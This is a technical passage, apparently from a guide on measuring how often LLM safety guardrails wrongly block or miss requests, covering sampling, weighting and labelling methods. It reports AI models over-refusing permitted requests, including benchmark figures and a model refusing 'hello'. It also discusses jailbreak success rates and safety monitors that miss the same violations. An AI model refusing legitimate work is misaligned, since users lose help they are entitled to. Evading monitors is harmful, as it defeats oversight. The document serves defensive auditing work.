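Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, avoided this problem by generating replies offline to all 970 benchmark prompts, including those that the filter would have blocked. They used a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and a classifier called Jev. The prompt "What is suicide?" scored 0.59 for harmfulness, so an input filter with a threshold of 0.50 would have blocked it, but the reply scored 0.03. One author also read 40 replies to prompts that the benchmarks labelled harmful and found that six were safe.

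An auditor can do the same with sampled blocks by running the guarded model without the filter in a closed environment. This requires the exact model version and everything the model had read. On Fable 5, the checks cover memory, files and search results as well as the user's message, so when the message looks harmless, something else may have triggered the block. Generating several replies also helps, since the model may answer differently each time. For agents that act on live systems, even these steps may not reproduce what would have happened.

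A block can be correct even when the model's reply would have been harmless. For example, a weak model may fail to help with a request for a weapon, but the policy may still forbid the request. The better default is to judge the request against the policy and use replies generated offline for unclear cases. Judging blocks by the reply suits guardrails designed to predict it, such as the one in *Safe responses matter* (2026), which examines the guarded model's internal activity to decide whether to release its output.

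A fallback model's reply shows whether the user received some help, and not what the stronger model would have written.

### Refusals the block log misses

The guarded model can also decline a request. This looks much like a block to the user, but the safety layer has allowed the request, so the log records no block. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a classifier refusal carries a special stop code, while a model's own refusal arrives as ordinary text. Neither counts as a technical error, so neither appears on a dashboard of error rates. However, an Anthropic billing guide for Fable 5 describes both kinds of refusal as carrying the code. An auditor can check which description is correct by sending a few requests that the model reliably declines.

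Suppose the model in the running example declines 2,000 of the 998,500 requests that the layer allows, and the policy permits 1,200 of those 2,000. Adding the layer's 700 false blocks, users get 1,900 wrong refusals a day, or 0.19% of permitted requests. Only the 700 false blocks appear in the block log.

Refusals are hard to detect reliably in text. The simplest method searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry". In *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), which compared methods on replies to 50 harmful instructions, this found only 36% of the refusals that humans had identified. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), phrase search matched the human verdict on 90.0% of the replies on which annotators agreed, against 96.3% for the classifier WildGuard. Across all replies, WildGuard matched the majority verdict on 89.5%. Language models used as judges can also mistake real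 answers for refusals. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), three people checked 500 replies that a judge had labelled refusals and found that 27.2% contained a real answer.

Classifiers that look for harmful content are a poor way to detect refusals. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that a refusal is safe content, so a tool that separates safe from harmful replies cannot tell a refusal from a helpful answer to a harmless question. Such a classifier did find 84% of refusals in *Beyond a Single Direction*, but that test used only harmful instructions, where a safe reply is usually a refusal.

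Labellers also need a rule for partial answers. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) instructs its judge not to count a reply as a refusal if it answers part of the request, adds a warning but still helps, or asks a normal clarifying question. Campbell and colleagues do count vague guidance that avoids useful detail as a refusal. In RefusalBench, counting hedged and partial answers as refusals raises the average refusal rate on benign tasks from 20.0% to 38.0%.

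With a rule in place, an auditor can run a detector over all replies and label a sample of its hits. Labelling is essential because refusals are rare. In the example service, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary answers would produce five times as many false hits as there are real refusals. Labelling a small sample of the unflagged replies will show whether the detector misses many refusals.

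Routing after a block can also distort the count. Once a conversation on Anthropic's API has fallen back to a weaker model, later requests that permit fallback can go straight to that model for about an hour. One flagged request followed by nine others may appear as a single refusal, even though the weaker model answered all ten. An auditor can correct for this by also counting the requests that went straight to the weaker model.

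### Appeals, complaints and silence

Users' reactions to blocks are easy to collect but can be a poor measure of error. Meta's *Appealed content* warns against using appeals this way because a spam attack, for example, can lead to more removals and more appeals without more mistakes. Reversed decisions are also an imperfect measure, because Meta sometimes restores a post whose removal was correct at the time, such as one with a link that has since stopped being malicious (Meta's *Restored content*).

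Most people who lose content never appeal. *Outside Looking In* (2022) cites figures from mid-2019, when users appealed less than 1% of Facebook's 4.8 billion removals over two quarters and the company restored 10.1 million items. Counting only the restored items as errors gives an error rate of 0.2%. Meta's sampled precision for 2026 implies an error rate of about 9%. The years and systems differ, but a gap that large is a good reason to distrust error rates based on appeals.

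People who complain are likely to be confident, persistent and sure that the block was wrong. They must also know that it happened. Anthropic at first hid one Fable 5 safeguard on frontier language model work, then made it visible after criticism (Fortune, 2026). In an explanation quoted by the developer Simon Willison, the company said that hidden safeguards could be narrower and have very few false positives. While the safeguard was hidden, users could not test this claim by complaining. Automatic fallback probably also reduces complaints, since people still get an answer.

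Suppose that in the running example, 2% of wrongly blocked users and 0.5% of rightly blocked users complain. With one block per user, that makes 14 and 4 complaints a day. If a more prominent feedback button doubles both percentages, complaints rise from 18 to 36 with no change in errors. Doubling the number of wrong blocks would produce a similar rise.

Rephrasing and abandoned sessions are harder still to interpret. An honest user may reword a blocked question, as Anthropic recommends, but someone trying to evade the filter does the same. People also leave sessions for many reasons. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) found that repeating a refusal word for word led users to escalate or stop interacting. Yet in *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026), 49 of 67 exchanges had no relevant later message from the user, although none of the exchanges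 had been blocked. The paper treats these outcomes as unknown, and silence after a block should be treated the same way.

Complaints are much better than random samples at finding specific faults. A June 2026 news report, *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, describes a bug report from Mike Famulare, a disease modeller. Fable 5 fell back to another model on the first turn of nearly every session on Famulare's account, including one where the only input was "hello!". A random sample of 300 blocks might well miss a fault confined to a few accounts. TSPA's *User Appeals*, a guide from a professional association for trust and safety staff, notes that free-text appeals can reveal a lot about enforcement but may also contain false information.

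An auditor can use complaints without biasing the false-block rate. The auditor labels every block that drew a complaint and a random sample of the rest, then weights each group's rate by the number of blocks in the group.

### Over-refusal benchmarks

Over-refusal benchmarks use harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. XSTest has 250 of these and 200 unsafe prompts. When Cognetti and Krishnamachari tested on XSTest, 27 of the safe prompts went unanswered with the input filter, compared with three without it. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 4.00% on XSTest for a guardrail, or ten of the safe prompts.

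An FPR of 4% can't be the live rate of the example service, which blocks only 0.15% of all requests. But the same classifier could have an FPR of 4% on XSTest and 0.070% on live traffic. If 1% of permitted requests resemble XSTest prompts and the classifier blocks 4% of those and 0.03% of the others, the overall FPR is

0.01 × 4% + 0.99 × 0.03% = 0.070%

To convert a benchmark rate into a rate for live traffic, an auditor would need a sample of that traffic to measure how common such prompts are and how the classifier treats all others.

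Benchmarks can also make a guardrail look better than it is. *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails* (Zhang and Ren, 2025) describes guardrails that were trained on human writing from sources such as social media and did reasonably well on narrow benchmarks. In deployment they received machine-written text on any subject, and false refusals made them almost unusable. Refusal rates can also depend on the application's instructions to the model. When Weidener and colleagues varied these instructions on a subset of their prompts, refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for the Claude models they tested, but by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the others.

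Benchmarks are good for comparing model versions because the prompts stay the same. In RefusalBench, refusals of benign tasks rose from 33.3% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 76.6% with Opus 4.7, while both models refused every task in the highest-risk group. On live traffic, a change in what users asked could have hidden or exaggerated that difference.

Fixed test sets can also cover requests that have disappeared from the log. Biologists who learn that a service blocks their work may stop asking, and the measured false positive rate then falls even though the classifier hasn't improved. A fixed set of biology questions would still show the false blocks.

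## Measuring missed violations from allowed requests

Missed violations are much harder to count than wrong blocks. In the running example, only about one in 5,000 of the 998,500 allowed requests is a violation, so an auditor who samples carelessly may label thousands of requests without finding any.

### What a random sample finds

With 200 misses among the day's 998,500 allowed requests, a random sample of 5,000 contains about one miss on average. Each miss found represents about 200 in the day's traffic, so finding one more or one fewer greatly changes the estimated false negative rate (FNR).

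| Misses in the sample | Chance | Estimated misses per day | Estimated FNR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 37% | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 37% | 200 | 20% |
| 2 | 18% | 399 | 33% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 599 or more | 43% or more |

An auditor who finds exactly one miss estimates the number of daily misses correctly, but mostly by luck. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 1,100 misses a day, or a false negative rate of 1% to 58%.

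A random sample with no violations doesn't show that the layer missed none. If a share p of allowed requests are violations, the chance that n random requests include no violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit of roughly 3/n, known as the rule of three. Drug regulators use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and it also works for subgroups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. For 5,000 labels without a miss, the upper limit is 0.06%, or about 600 misses a day among about 1 million allowed requests. At that limit, the layer would be missing 43% of violations. An auditor shouldn't report the upper limit as the miss rate, because it isn't a best estimate.

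Larger random samples quickly become unaffordable. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, studied how social media platforms could estimate the share of violations they catch. They aimed for an estimate of the remaining violations within 20% of the true value, with 95% probability. In the running example that takes about 96 observed misses, and so about 480,000 random labels. (Wei and colleagues use "false negative rate" for the false omission rate, which is a thousand times smaller in the running example.)

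Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) ran into the same problem in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, when they trained classifiers at Redwood Research to reject story continuations in which a character gets hurt. They had people label 100,033 continuations at least twice each, and 2,447 described injuries. Each of the four classifiers missed two or three of these. The paper warns that random sampling is a very expensive way to measure such reliable classifiers, since the best and worst differed by only one missed injury. This happened even though injuries were about 24 times as common in that test as violations are in the running example.

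### Sampling by score band

The auditor can do much better by using the scores in the log, because missed violations tend to score higher than harmless requests, even below the blocking threshold. In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the allowed requests into bands by score, then samples and weights each band separately, as with the customer groups among the blocked requests. The score should be one that every request has, such as the first classifier's score in a cascade.

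For each band h, let N_h be the number of requests, n_h the number of labels and m_h the number of misses found. The estimated total number of misses is

M = Σ N_h × m_h / n_h

and its standard error is

SE = √( Σ N_h² × p_h(1 − p_h) / n_h )

where p_h is the share of the band's requests that are misses. (This ignores a small correction for sampling without replacement.) The estimate is unbiased even if the scores are poor, as Wei and colleagues stress, because the labels still determine what counts as a miss. Poor scores only make the estimate less precise.

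Kumar and Raj (2016), in *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources*, set out the main ways to divide a fixed number of labels, n, among the bands. The most precise, often called Neyman allocation, is

n_h = n × N_h S_h / Σ N_k S_k, with S_h = √( p_h(1 − p_h) )

A band gets more labels if it is large or contains a mix of misses and harmless requests. The table shows how the formula divides 5,000 labels among invented bands in the running example.

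| Score band | Allowed requests | Misses | Share that are misses | Labels | Requests per label |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 950,000 | 20 | 0.002% | 3,283 | 289 |
| Middle | 45,000 | 60 | 0.13% | 1,237 | 36 |
| High | 3,500 | 120 | 3.4% | 480 | 7.3 |

The low band gets about two-thirds of the labels, although the auditor will rarely find a miss there. It contains 95% of the traffic, so even a tiny miss rate could add many misses to the total.

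The next table compares this allocation with simpler ones.

| Design, 5,000 labels | Low / middle / high | Misses found, on average | Standard error on the 200 misses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Simple random sample | about 4,757 / 225 / 18 | 1 | 200 |
| Bands in proportion to size | 4,757 / 225 / 18 | 1 | 198 |
| Same number from each band | 1,667 / 1,667 / 1,667 | 59 | 115 |
| Neyman allocation | 3,283 / 1,237 / 480 | 18 | 94 |

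Neyman allocation cuts the standard error from 200 to 94. A simple random sample would need about 22,600 labels to match that. Dividing the labels in proportion to band size barely helps, because the high band contains most of the misses but gets only 18 labels. The number of misses found is a poor measure of a design. Equal allocation finds three times as many misses as Neyman allocation, but nearly all of them come from the high band, where the auditor needs them least.

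Even the best design gives an imprecise estimate for a single day. An estimate of 200 misses with a standard error of 94 gives a 95% range of about 16 to 384 misses, or an FNR between 2% and 32%. If the auditor repeats the sample for 30 days and rates are stable, the standard error of the daily average falls to 94/√30, or about 17, which gives an FNR of 20% ± 2.7 percentage points. Uncertainty about the 800 correct blocks adds almost nothing to this margin if the auditor also labels 300 blocked requests a day. The 30 daily samples require 150,000 labels of allowed requests, and the monthly average can obscure a week with a higher FNR.

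### Choosing the allocation in practice

Neyman allocation requires the auditor to know the miss rate in each band before measuring it. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, consider it generally infeasible for monitoring for this reason, and allocate labels in proportion to band size. Kumar and Raj suggest a pilot in which the auditor labels a few requests from each band, estimates the miss rates and uses them to allocate the remaining labels. A small pilot gives bad estimates, while a large one uses up the budget by splitting it equally among the bands.

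Pilots work badly when misses are as rare as in the running example. With 200 pilot labels per band, the chance of finding any miss in the low band is 0.4%. The estimated miss rate there would almost always be zero, so the formula would assign no further labels to that band, which holds 95% of the traffic. Wei and colleagues prevent this by adding one imaginary miss and one imaginary harmless request to each band's pilot results. But this raises the low band's estimated miss rate to about one in 200, which is far too high. After a typical pilot, with no misses in the low and middle bands and seven in the high band, the formula would assign nearly 4,600 of the 5,000 labels to the low band, and the standard error would be about 136.

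Equal allocation, which requires no pilot, does better than that. It seems the best choice for the first few weeks. The auditor can then use the accumulated results to move towards Neyman allocation. Small mistakes in the allocation reduce precision only slightly and cause no bias, provided the auditor weights the labels by the allocation actually used.

The position of the bands also matters, and when misses are as rare as in the running example, the top band should be narrow. Wei and colleagues simulated an audit on 1.7 million news comments. A filter using ten keywords had caught only 33% of the toxic comments, despite an accuracy of nearly 95%. Stratifying the comments it let through by a language model's score reduced the labelling needed by up to half. Bands with equal numbers of comments worked best among the practical options, but 4.1% of these comments were toxic, about 200 times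 the share of misses in the running example. In that example, three equal-sized bands would put nearly all the misses in one band of 333,000 requests, and the standard error would be about 154 even with the best allocation.

Requests whose check failed have no score, so they need their own band. They may be few, but Leong's tests suggest that checks can fail more often on attacks than on simple harmless prompts.

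### Weighting each request: Pinterest's design

Instead of using bands, an auditor can give each request its own chance of selection. Pinterest, a service for sharing images, has done this daily for over a year, as described by Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. The company estimates the share of views that go to violating posts. Each post j gets the weight

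w_j = C_j^ν × (s_j^γ + ε)

Here C_j is the number of views that day and s_j is a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and scores affect selection. Pinterest sets both to 1 in production. The small constant ε is a floor that gives every viewed post some chance of selection, however low its score. Posts without a score get a substitute, such as the day's median.

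Drawing a sample in proportion to these weights would normally require the day's total weight, which nobody knows until the day ends. Pinterest avoids this with weighted reservoir sampling. The software draws a random number U between 0 and 1 for each post and computes the key

κ_j = −ln(U_j) / w_j

The software then keeps the m posts with the smallest keys, where m is the label budget. A larger weight makes a small key more likely. For U = 0.5, a post with weight 0.6 gets a key of about 1.2, and one with weight 0.01 gets about 69. The software also stores τ, the largest key it kept, because a post's inclusion probability is approximately 1 − exp(−w_j τ). If τ is 0.25, these two posts had about a 14% and a 0.25% chance of being included.

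This method suits model requests well because the service can sample them as they arrive while holding at most m candidate texts at a time. Calculating the inclusion probabilities requires each sampled request's weight and the day's τ, so the log must store both.

After labelling, the estimator gives each post a weight that is inversely proportional to its chance of selection. With Y_j = 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and p_j for the post's share of the total weight, the estimated share of violating views is

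θ = Σ (C_j Y_j / p_j) / Σ (C_j / p_j)

where both sums run over the sampled posts. Strictly, this version assumes that the same post can be drawn more than once, but Dobi and colleagues report similar results for sampling without repeats. The reweighting keeps the risk scores from determining the answer. If the scores get worse, the estimate becomes less precise without shifting systematically up or down.

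#### How much weighting helps

With the same number of labels, Pinterest's samples contained 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as many violations in three policy areas as samples weighted by views alone. This is the best production evidence for the method. However, the extra violations mostly come from high-scoring posts, each of which counts for less, so these ratios don't measure how many fewer labels Pinterest needs.

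The paper's simulation measures precision directly by repeatedly drawing 10,000 labels from 300,000 invented posts, of which 0.5% violate the policy. Raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, as much as using roughly 3.4 times as many labels would. Raising γ to 2 narrowed it by about another 15%. At a γ of 4, violations made up a fifth of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at 1 because a few posts with very large correction weights dominated each estimate.

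Dobi and colleagues watch for this with the effective sample size, an approximate measure of how many equally weighted labels the sample is worth:

ESS = (Σ a_i)² / Σ a_i², with a_i = C_i / p_i

In the simulation, the effective sample size fell from 43% of the labels at γ = 1 to 8% at γ = 2 and about 1% at γ = 4. But it doesn't reflect every problem. When the simulated risk scores became much less accurate, the confidence interval widened by 63% while the effective sample size stayed about the same. The interval widened because the sample contained fewer violations, so Pinterest's dashboards also track the number of violations in the sample.

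#### What changes for model requests

A Pinterest post can have a million views, all of which count, but a request to a model usually has one reader, so C_j is 1 and drops out of the formulas. The result is the share of allowed requests that violate the policy. The log gives the exact number of allowed requests, so the auditor can also estimate the total number of misses as the average of Y_j / p_j over the sample. A provider that cares more about some misses than others can replace views with a measure of severity. If severity only affects the chance of selection, the result is still a count of misses. If it also replaces C_j in the estimator, the result is the share of severity, a different quantity that needs its own name.

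The next table applies the method to the running example, assuming that every request scores 0.01 in the low band, 0.20 in the middle band and 0.60 in the high band.

| Selection weight | Misses represented by one low-band miss | Effective sample size | Standard error on the 200 misses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Same for all (γ = 0) | 200 | 5,000 | 200 |
| Score (γ = 1) | 412 | about 2,540 | 101 |
| Score squared (γ = 2) | 6,310 | about 170 | 357 |
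| Score squared plus 0.005 | 320 | about 3,270 | 95 |

Weighting by score is nearly as good as Neyman allocation, even though it halves the effective sample size. Weighting by the squared score is worse than random sampling because it selects very few requests from the low band. A floor of 0.005 fixes this, so the floor improves precision as well as helping to avoid bias.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro combine score bands with individual weights by dividing cases into bands and then sampling by score within each. On a proprietary dataset with an error rate of 0.44%, 500 labels chosen this way gave an estimate as precise as about 3,160 random labels would, compared with about 1,290 for bands alone and 2,090 for score weighting alone. At 2,500 labels, score weighting alone did slightly better than the combination. The paper measures all errors together, and its lowest error rate is about 22 times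 the share of misses in the running example. Plain bands are probably better for a first audit because they are easier to explain and check.

### Why labelling only suspicious requests gives the wrong answer

Providers often label the requests that their classifiers already score as suspicious. These labels help find violations, but they make the FNR look too low. Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) explains that it arises when patients who test positive are more likely than others to get the definitive examination.

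In the running example, labelling only blocked requests would find 800 violations and no misses, so the FNR would appear to be zero. Labelling all 3,500 high-scoring allowed requests as well would find 120 misses and raise the apparent FNR to 120/920, or 13%. The true FNR is 20%, because the other 80 misses are in score bands where no requests were labelled. Weighting can't correct this, because the labelled requests can't represent requests that had no chance of being selected.

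An auditor can correct the false negative rate (FNR) for uneven sampling if every request had a known, nonzero chance of selection. For example, a safety layer might block 800 violations and miss 200 among a million allowed requests. An auditor who labels all the blocked requests and a random 5,000 allowed ones would typically find the 800 blocked violations and one missed violation. Dividing 1 by 801 gives an FNR of 0.1%. Each labeled allowed request represents 200, so the one miss should count as 200, which gives the correct FNR of 200 out of 1,000, or 20%.

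*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) shows the same effect with an invented cancer scan given to 500 people. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and five have cancer. If we count only the biopsied patients, the scan seems to catch 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. If we apply each group's biopsy cancer rate to the whole group, it catches about 67 of 117, or 57%.

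This correction assumes that selection for biopsy depends only on the scan result. The equivalent assumption for a decision log fails when reviewers pick requests because the text or the account looks odd. Such requests may be more likely to be violations than others with the same score. Reviewers can still label them, but the auditor should keep them out of the random sample unless the random draw also selected them.

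### When one miss counts for hundreds

The corrected estimate depends heavily on a few cases. In the cancer example, the corrected detection rate would be 87% if one of the 40 biopsied people with normal scans had cancer and 77% if two did, so one patient out of 500 changes the result by ten percentage points.

A safety layer's low-score band has the same problem. On a typical day, the Neyman sample in the running example might contain no misses from the low band, two from the middle and 16 from the high band. The estimate is then about 189 misses, an FNR of 19%. If the sample also includes one miss from the low band, that miss counts for 289, raising the estimate to about 479 and the FNR to 37%, although the service has not changed. This happens on about 7% of days, or two days a month.

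Dropping the odd case as an outlier would remove all 20 low-band misses from the estimate. They are a tenth of the total and may be the most worrying, since a well-disguised attack would get a low score. The auditor should have a second person check the label, because a wrong label would change the estimate as much as a real miss. If the label is right, the auditor keeps the case and reports the average over a longer period. Pinterest similarly flags days on which a few heavily weighted posts dominate the estimate, and has experts review those posts.

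Even a month of samples will contain only about two low-band misses. There is a 13% chance of finding none, in which case the upper limit by the rule of three would be 29 misses a day in that band. The usual confidence interval of plus or minus two standard errors is unreliable with so few cases. In a simulation by Cronin and Vickers with 5,000 patients, a tenth of them verified, 95% confidence intervals contained the true accuracy only 77% of the time. An auditor should publish the number of misses found in each band along with the total, so that readers can see how little evidence there is for the low band.

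### Planted test cases

Because real misses are rare, a provider can also send its own violating requests through the live system and count how many get through. Airports test baggage screening this way. Software inserts pictures of guns or bombs into X-ray images of real bags, and airports measure performance by the share that a security officer spots.

Planted cases take little effort and give precise estimates. With 1,000 of them and a true miss rate of 20%, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points, slightly smaller than the margin from a month of sampling with 150,000 labels. They also reveal a broken component quickly. If a software update makes all second-stage checks fail, the catch rate on planted cases will drop within minutes.

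However, the result applies only to the kinds of requests that the provider planted. Suppose the example layer misses 5% of plainly worded violations and 42.5% of disguised ones. If 40% of real violations are disguised, the true FNR is 20%, but a planted set in which only 10% are disguised would give about 9%. The provider could reweight the results if it knew the real mixture, but learning that requires a sample of real traffic. Planted cases also can't measure prevalence or the number of real misses.

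Even airports struggle to make planted test images realistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 security officers rated 600 planted images from an airport where officers detected 88% of such images. The raters judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for objects inserted among loose items in a tray and 8% for those inserted into bags.

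Planted requests may be unusually easy for a classifier to catch if they share a template or come from a model whose writing resembles the classifier's training data. Reworded versions of real misses found in earlier audits are probably the best starting point. The log needs to mark planted requests so that analysts can exclude them from traffic figures, but the classifiers must not have access to the marker.

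### A second detector

Another option is to run a second classifier over allowed requests and label the ones it flags. Every confirmed violation is a miss, so their count is the minimum number of misses. Estimating the full number requires an assumption about the violations that both classifiers miss.

Capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals, can estimate how many violations the safety layer missed. Suppose the layer catches 800 violations and the second detector catches 600, with 480 caught by both. If the two detect violations independently, the total is 800 × 600 / 480 = 1,000, so the layer missed 200. But if both rely on similar clues, the overlap will be larger. With an overlap of 560, the formula gives a total of 857 and only 57 misses, an FNR of 7% instead of 20%.

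Monitors are unlikely to miss violations independently. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found that 15 of 21 pairs of monitors missed the same requests more often than independence would predict. An FNR estimated by capture–recapture is therefore likely to be too low.

The second detector is more useful for choosing which requests to label. If its scores moved 15 of the 20 low-band misses into the high band, with the band sizes unchanged, the standard error for 5,000 labels would fall from 94 to about 64. This improvement doesn't depend on independence, and a bad second detector would at worst waste some labels.

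### Reports from outside

Users, researchers and police sometimes report harmful replies that a safety layer let through. A confirmed report proves that a miss occurred, and it may reveal a kind of violation that neither the classifiers nor the test cases covered. An auditor can then search the log for similar requests.

The number of user reports is a poor measure of the number of misses. Dobi and colleagues note that people don't report content they were looking for, and on Pinterest, confirmed reports correlate only weakly with measured prevalence. The problem is probably worse for chatbots, because the only person who sees a harmful reply is often the one who asked for it. Drug safety guidance likewise advises against using voluntary reports to calculate how often a side effect occurs, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

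The auditor can still include reported requests in the estimate by putting them in a separate band and labeling every one, as with complaints about blocks. Each reported miss then counts once. If the auditor instead added a reported low-score miss to the random sample, it would count as 289 misses.

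## Labelling the sample and correcting for labelling errors

The sampling methods above assume that every label is correct, but labellers make mistakes. Violations are so rare among allowed requests that even a very low error rate can produce more mislabelled requests than there are violations. An auditor needs a procedure that keeps mistakes few and a way to measure the ones that remain.

### A labelling protocol

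Labellers need the written policy that applied at the time of the request, with worked examples of borderline cases. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), five people from the research group FAR.AI judged 600 replies to jailbreak attempts. They counted a jailbreak as successful only if the reply gave the harmful steps requested, whether it opened with a refusal or with "Sure". They didn't count harmful replies on a different topic, because the study measured whether attackers got what they wanted. Someone auditing a safety layer would need to count those replies, since they still violate the policy. Before starting, the five labelled the same ten examples, discussed their disagreements and revised the instructions.

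Labellers should not see the safety layer's verdict or score. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 people assigned themes to quotes from community conversations. People who saw a language model's suggestions often adopted them and felt more confident, but worked no faster. Grading the model against these labels significantly raised its measured performance. Assigning themes is more subjective than answering most policy questions, but judging borderline requests is subjective too. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a simple safeguard in which the person sees the model's answer only after recording a first judgement.

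Blocked and allowed requests should go into one mixed queue. A missing or cut-off reply reveals that a request was blocked, so labellers should judge each request before they see any reply.

A second person should independently label every apparent violation in the allowed sample and a random share of everything else. Raw agreement between the two says little when violations are rare. If two labellers each flag 10 of 1,000 requests and have none in common, they still agree on 98% of the requests. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

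κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is about zero in this example and would be 1 for perfect agreement. Timm and colleagues had a second person label 20% of their sample and got a kappa of 0.80.

When two labellers disagree, a more senior reviewer should decide, and the record should keep all the original labels. A cheaper option is a majority vote of three. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues compared this with a single trained reviewer in two policy areas. The majority vote found about 3 percentage points more of the violations, and its false positive rate was 1.9 points lower in one area and 1.3 points lower in the other.

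Some requests have no single right label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) gives examples, including toxic language and threats to physical safety, where the correct rating depends on how the rater reads the instructions. Labellers should be able to answer "undecidable", and the auditor should report the resulting range. If 150 of 300 blocked requests violate the policy, 130 do not and 20 are undecidable, precision is between 50% and 57%. In the allowed sample, even a few undecidable cases make the range too wide to be useful, so policy experts should try to resolve each of them.

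Labelling samples on dual-use subjects such as biology and cybersecurity requires experts in the field. The FAR.AI labellers specialised in attacking models, not in chemistry or biology, so for technical questions they checked only whether a reply was specific enough for an expert to assess. That is a reasonable test of whether a safeguard failed, but it doesn't distinguish a working recipe from a wrong one that is stated confidently. Experts also disagree with each other. When two specialists rated each of the study's technical test requests, they agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where harmful and legitimate uses overlap more.

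The gold set consists of examples that policy experts have labelled carefully. Mixing some of them, unmarked, into the ordinary queue shows how often each labeller makes mistakes. The gold set should include many permitted requests that resemble violations, because labelling permitted requests as violations is the error that most distorts estimates from allowed traffic.

Reading harmful text can distress reviewers. Most of the exposure comes from the blocked sample, where 300 requests contain about 160 violations, compared with about 18 among the 5,000 allowed requests in the score-band sample. At Pinterest, a language model does most of the labelling, and trained professionals with wellness support do targeted checks. Reviewers should be able to skip an item, and the auditor should record the skips, because reviewers are probably most likely to skip the worst material.

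### Rechecking more than the disagreements

Timm and colleagues used their human labels to test an automated evaluator that combined three scores from GPT-5.4-mini. The evaluator's results differed from the human labels on 84 of the 600 replies. It had apparently missed a successful jailbreak in 74 of these and raised a false alarm in the other ten. Reviewers then labelled all 84 again, seeing only the request and the reply. They confirmed 58 of the 74 misses and eight of the ten false alarms. The other 18 were mistakes by the first human labeller. Correcting them lowered the evaluator's measured false negative rate from 28.5% to 23.6% and its false positive rate from 2.9% to 2.3%.

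The human labelling mistakes mattered most where successful jailbreaks were rare. The first labellers marked five of 100 replies from GPT-5.5 as jailbroken, and the second review overturned all five. Without that review, the study would have reported a 5% success rate and concluded that the evaluator had missed every successful jailbreak.

However, the reviewers did not recheck the 516 replies on which the evaluator and the first labeller agreed. Rechecking only disagreements can only raise the evaluator's measured accuracy, because each overturned label turns an apparent error into an agreement, while any errors that the evaluator and labeller both made go uncorrected. Both had marked 330 replies as not jailbroken. If 16 of those were actually jailbroken, the evaluator's false negative rate would be 28%, about the same as before the review. An auditor should therefore add a random sample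 of agreed cases to the second review. This also keeps reviewers from assuming that every case they see is disputed.

### Language models as labellers

A language model can label far more requests than people can. Pinterest's system prompts a model with about 3,000 tokens of policy text to produce a label, a short reason and a confidence level. The system processes over a million items a day, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review.

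Label quality depends on the model and the prompt. In one policy area, Claude Opus 4.6's recall (the share of violations it found) was 14 percentage points lower than a single human reviewer's. Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall was 4 points higher than the human's, but it also produced more false positives. A majority vote of three model calls had recall 5 points lower than the human's and a false positive rate 2.7 points lower. Newer models may do better, but given the 18-point gap between these two models, an auditor can't assume that a strong general model is a good labeller.

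The labeller should also be as independent of the safety layer as possible, because if both fail to recognise a violation, the labeller will mark it as permitted. At Pinterest, the labelling model is separate from the models that enforce the rules, and its labels never trigger action against users.

### How a 0.1% error swamps a 0.02% rate

Suppose a language model labels all 998,500 allowed requests in the running example. It detects 90% of the violations (its sensitivity) and wrongly marks 0.1% of permitted requests as violations.

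| | Labelled a violation | Labelled permitted | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Violates the policy | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Permitted by the policy | 998 | 997,302 | 998,300 |
| Total | 1,178 | 997,322 | 998,500 |

The labelled violation rate is 0.118%, nearly six times the true rate of 0.02%. Counting all 1,178 apparent misses as real would put the safety layer's false negative rate (FNR) at 60% instead of 20%. These errors arise even with a very good labeller. With the 2.3% false positive rate of FAR.AI's evaluator, which did a different task, the labelled violation rate would be about 2.3%, more than 100 times the true rate.

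If the auditor knows the labeller's error rates, simple algebra removes the bias. Let θ be the true violation rate, r the labeller's sensitivity and f its false positive rate. The reported rate p consists of the violations it recognises and the permitted requests it wrongly flags:

p = rθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f) / (r − f)

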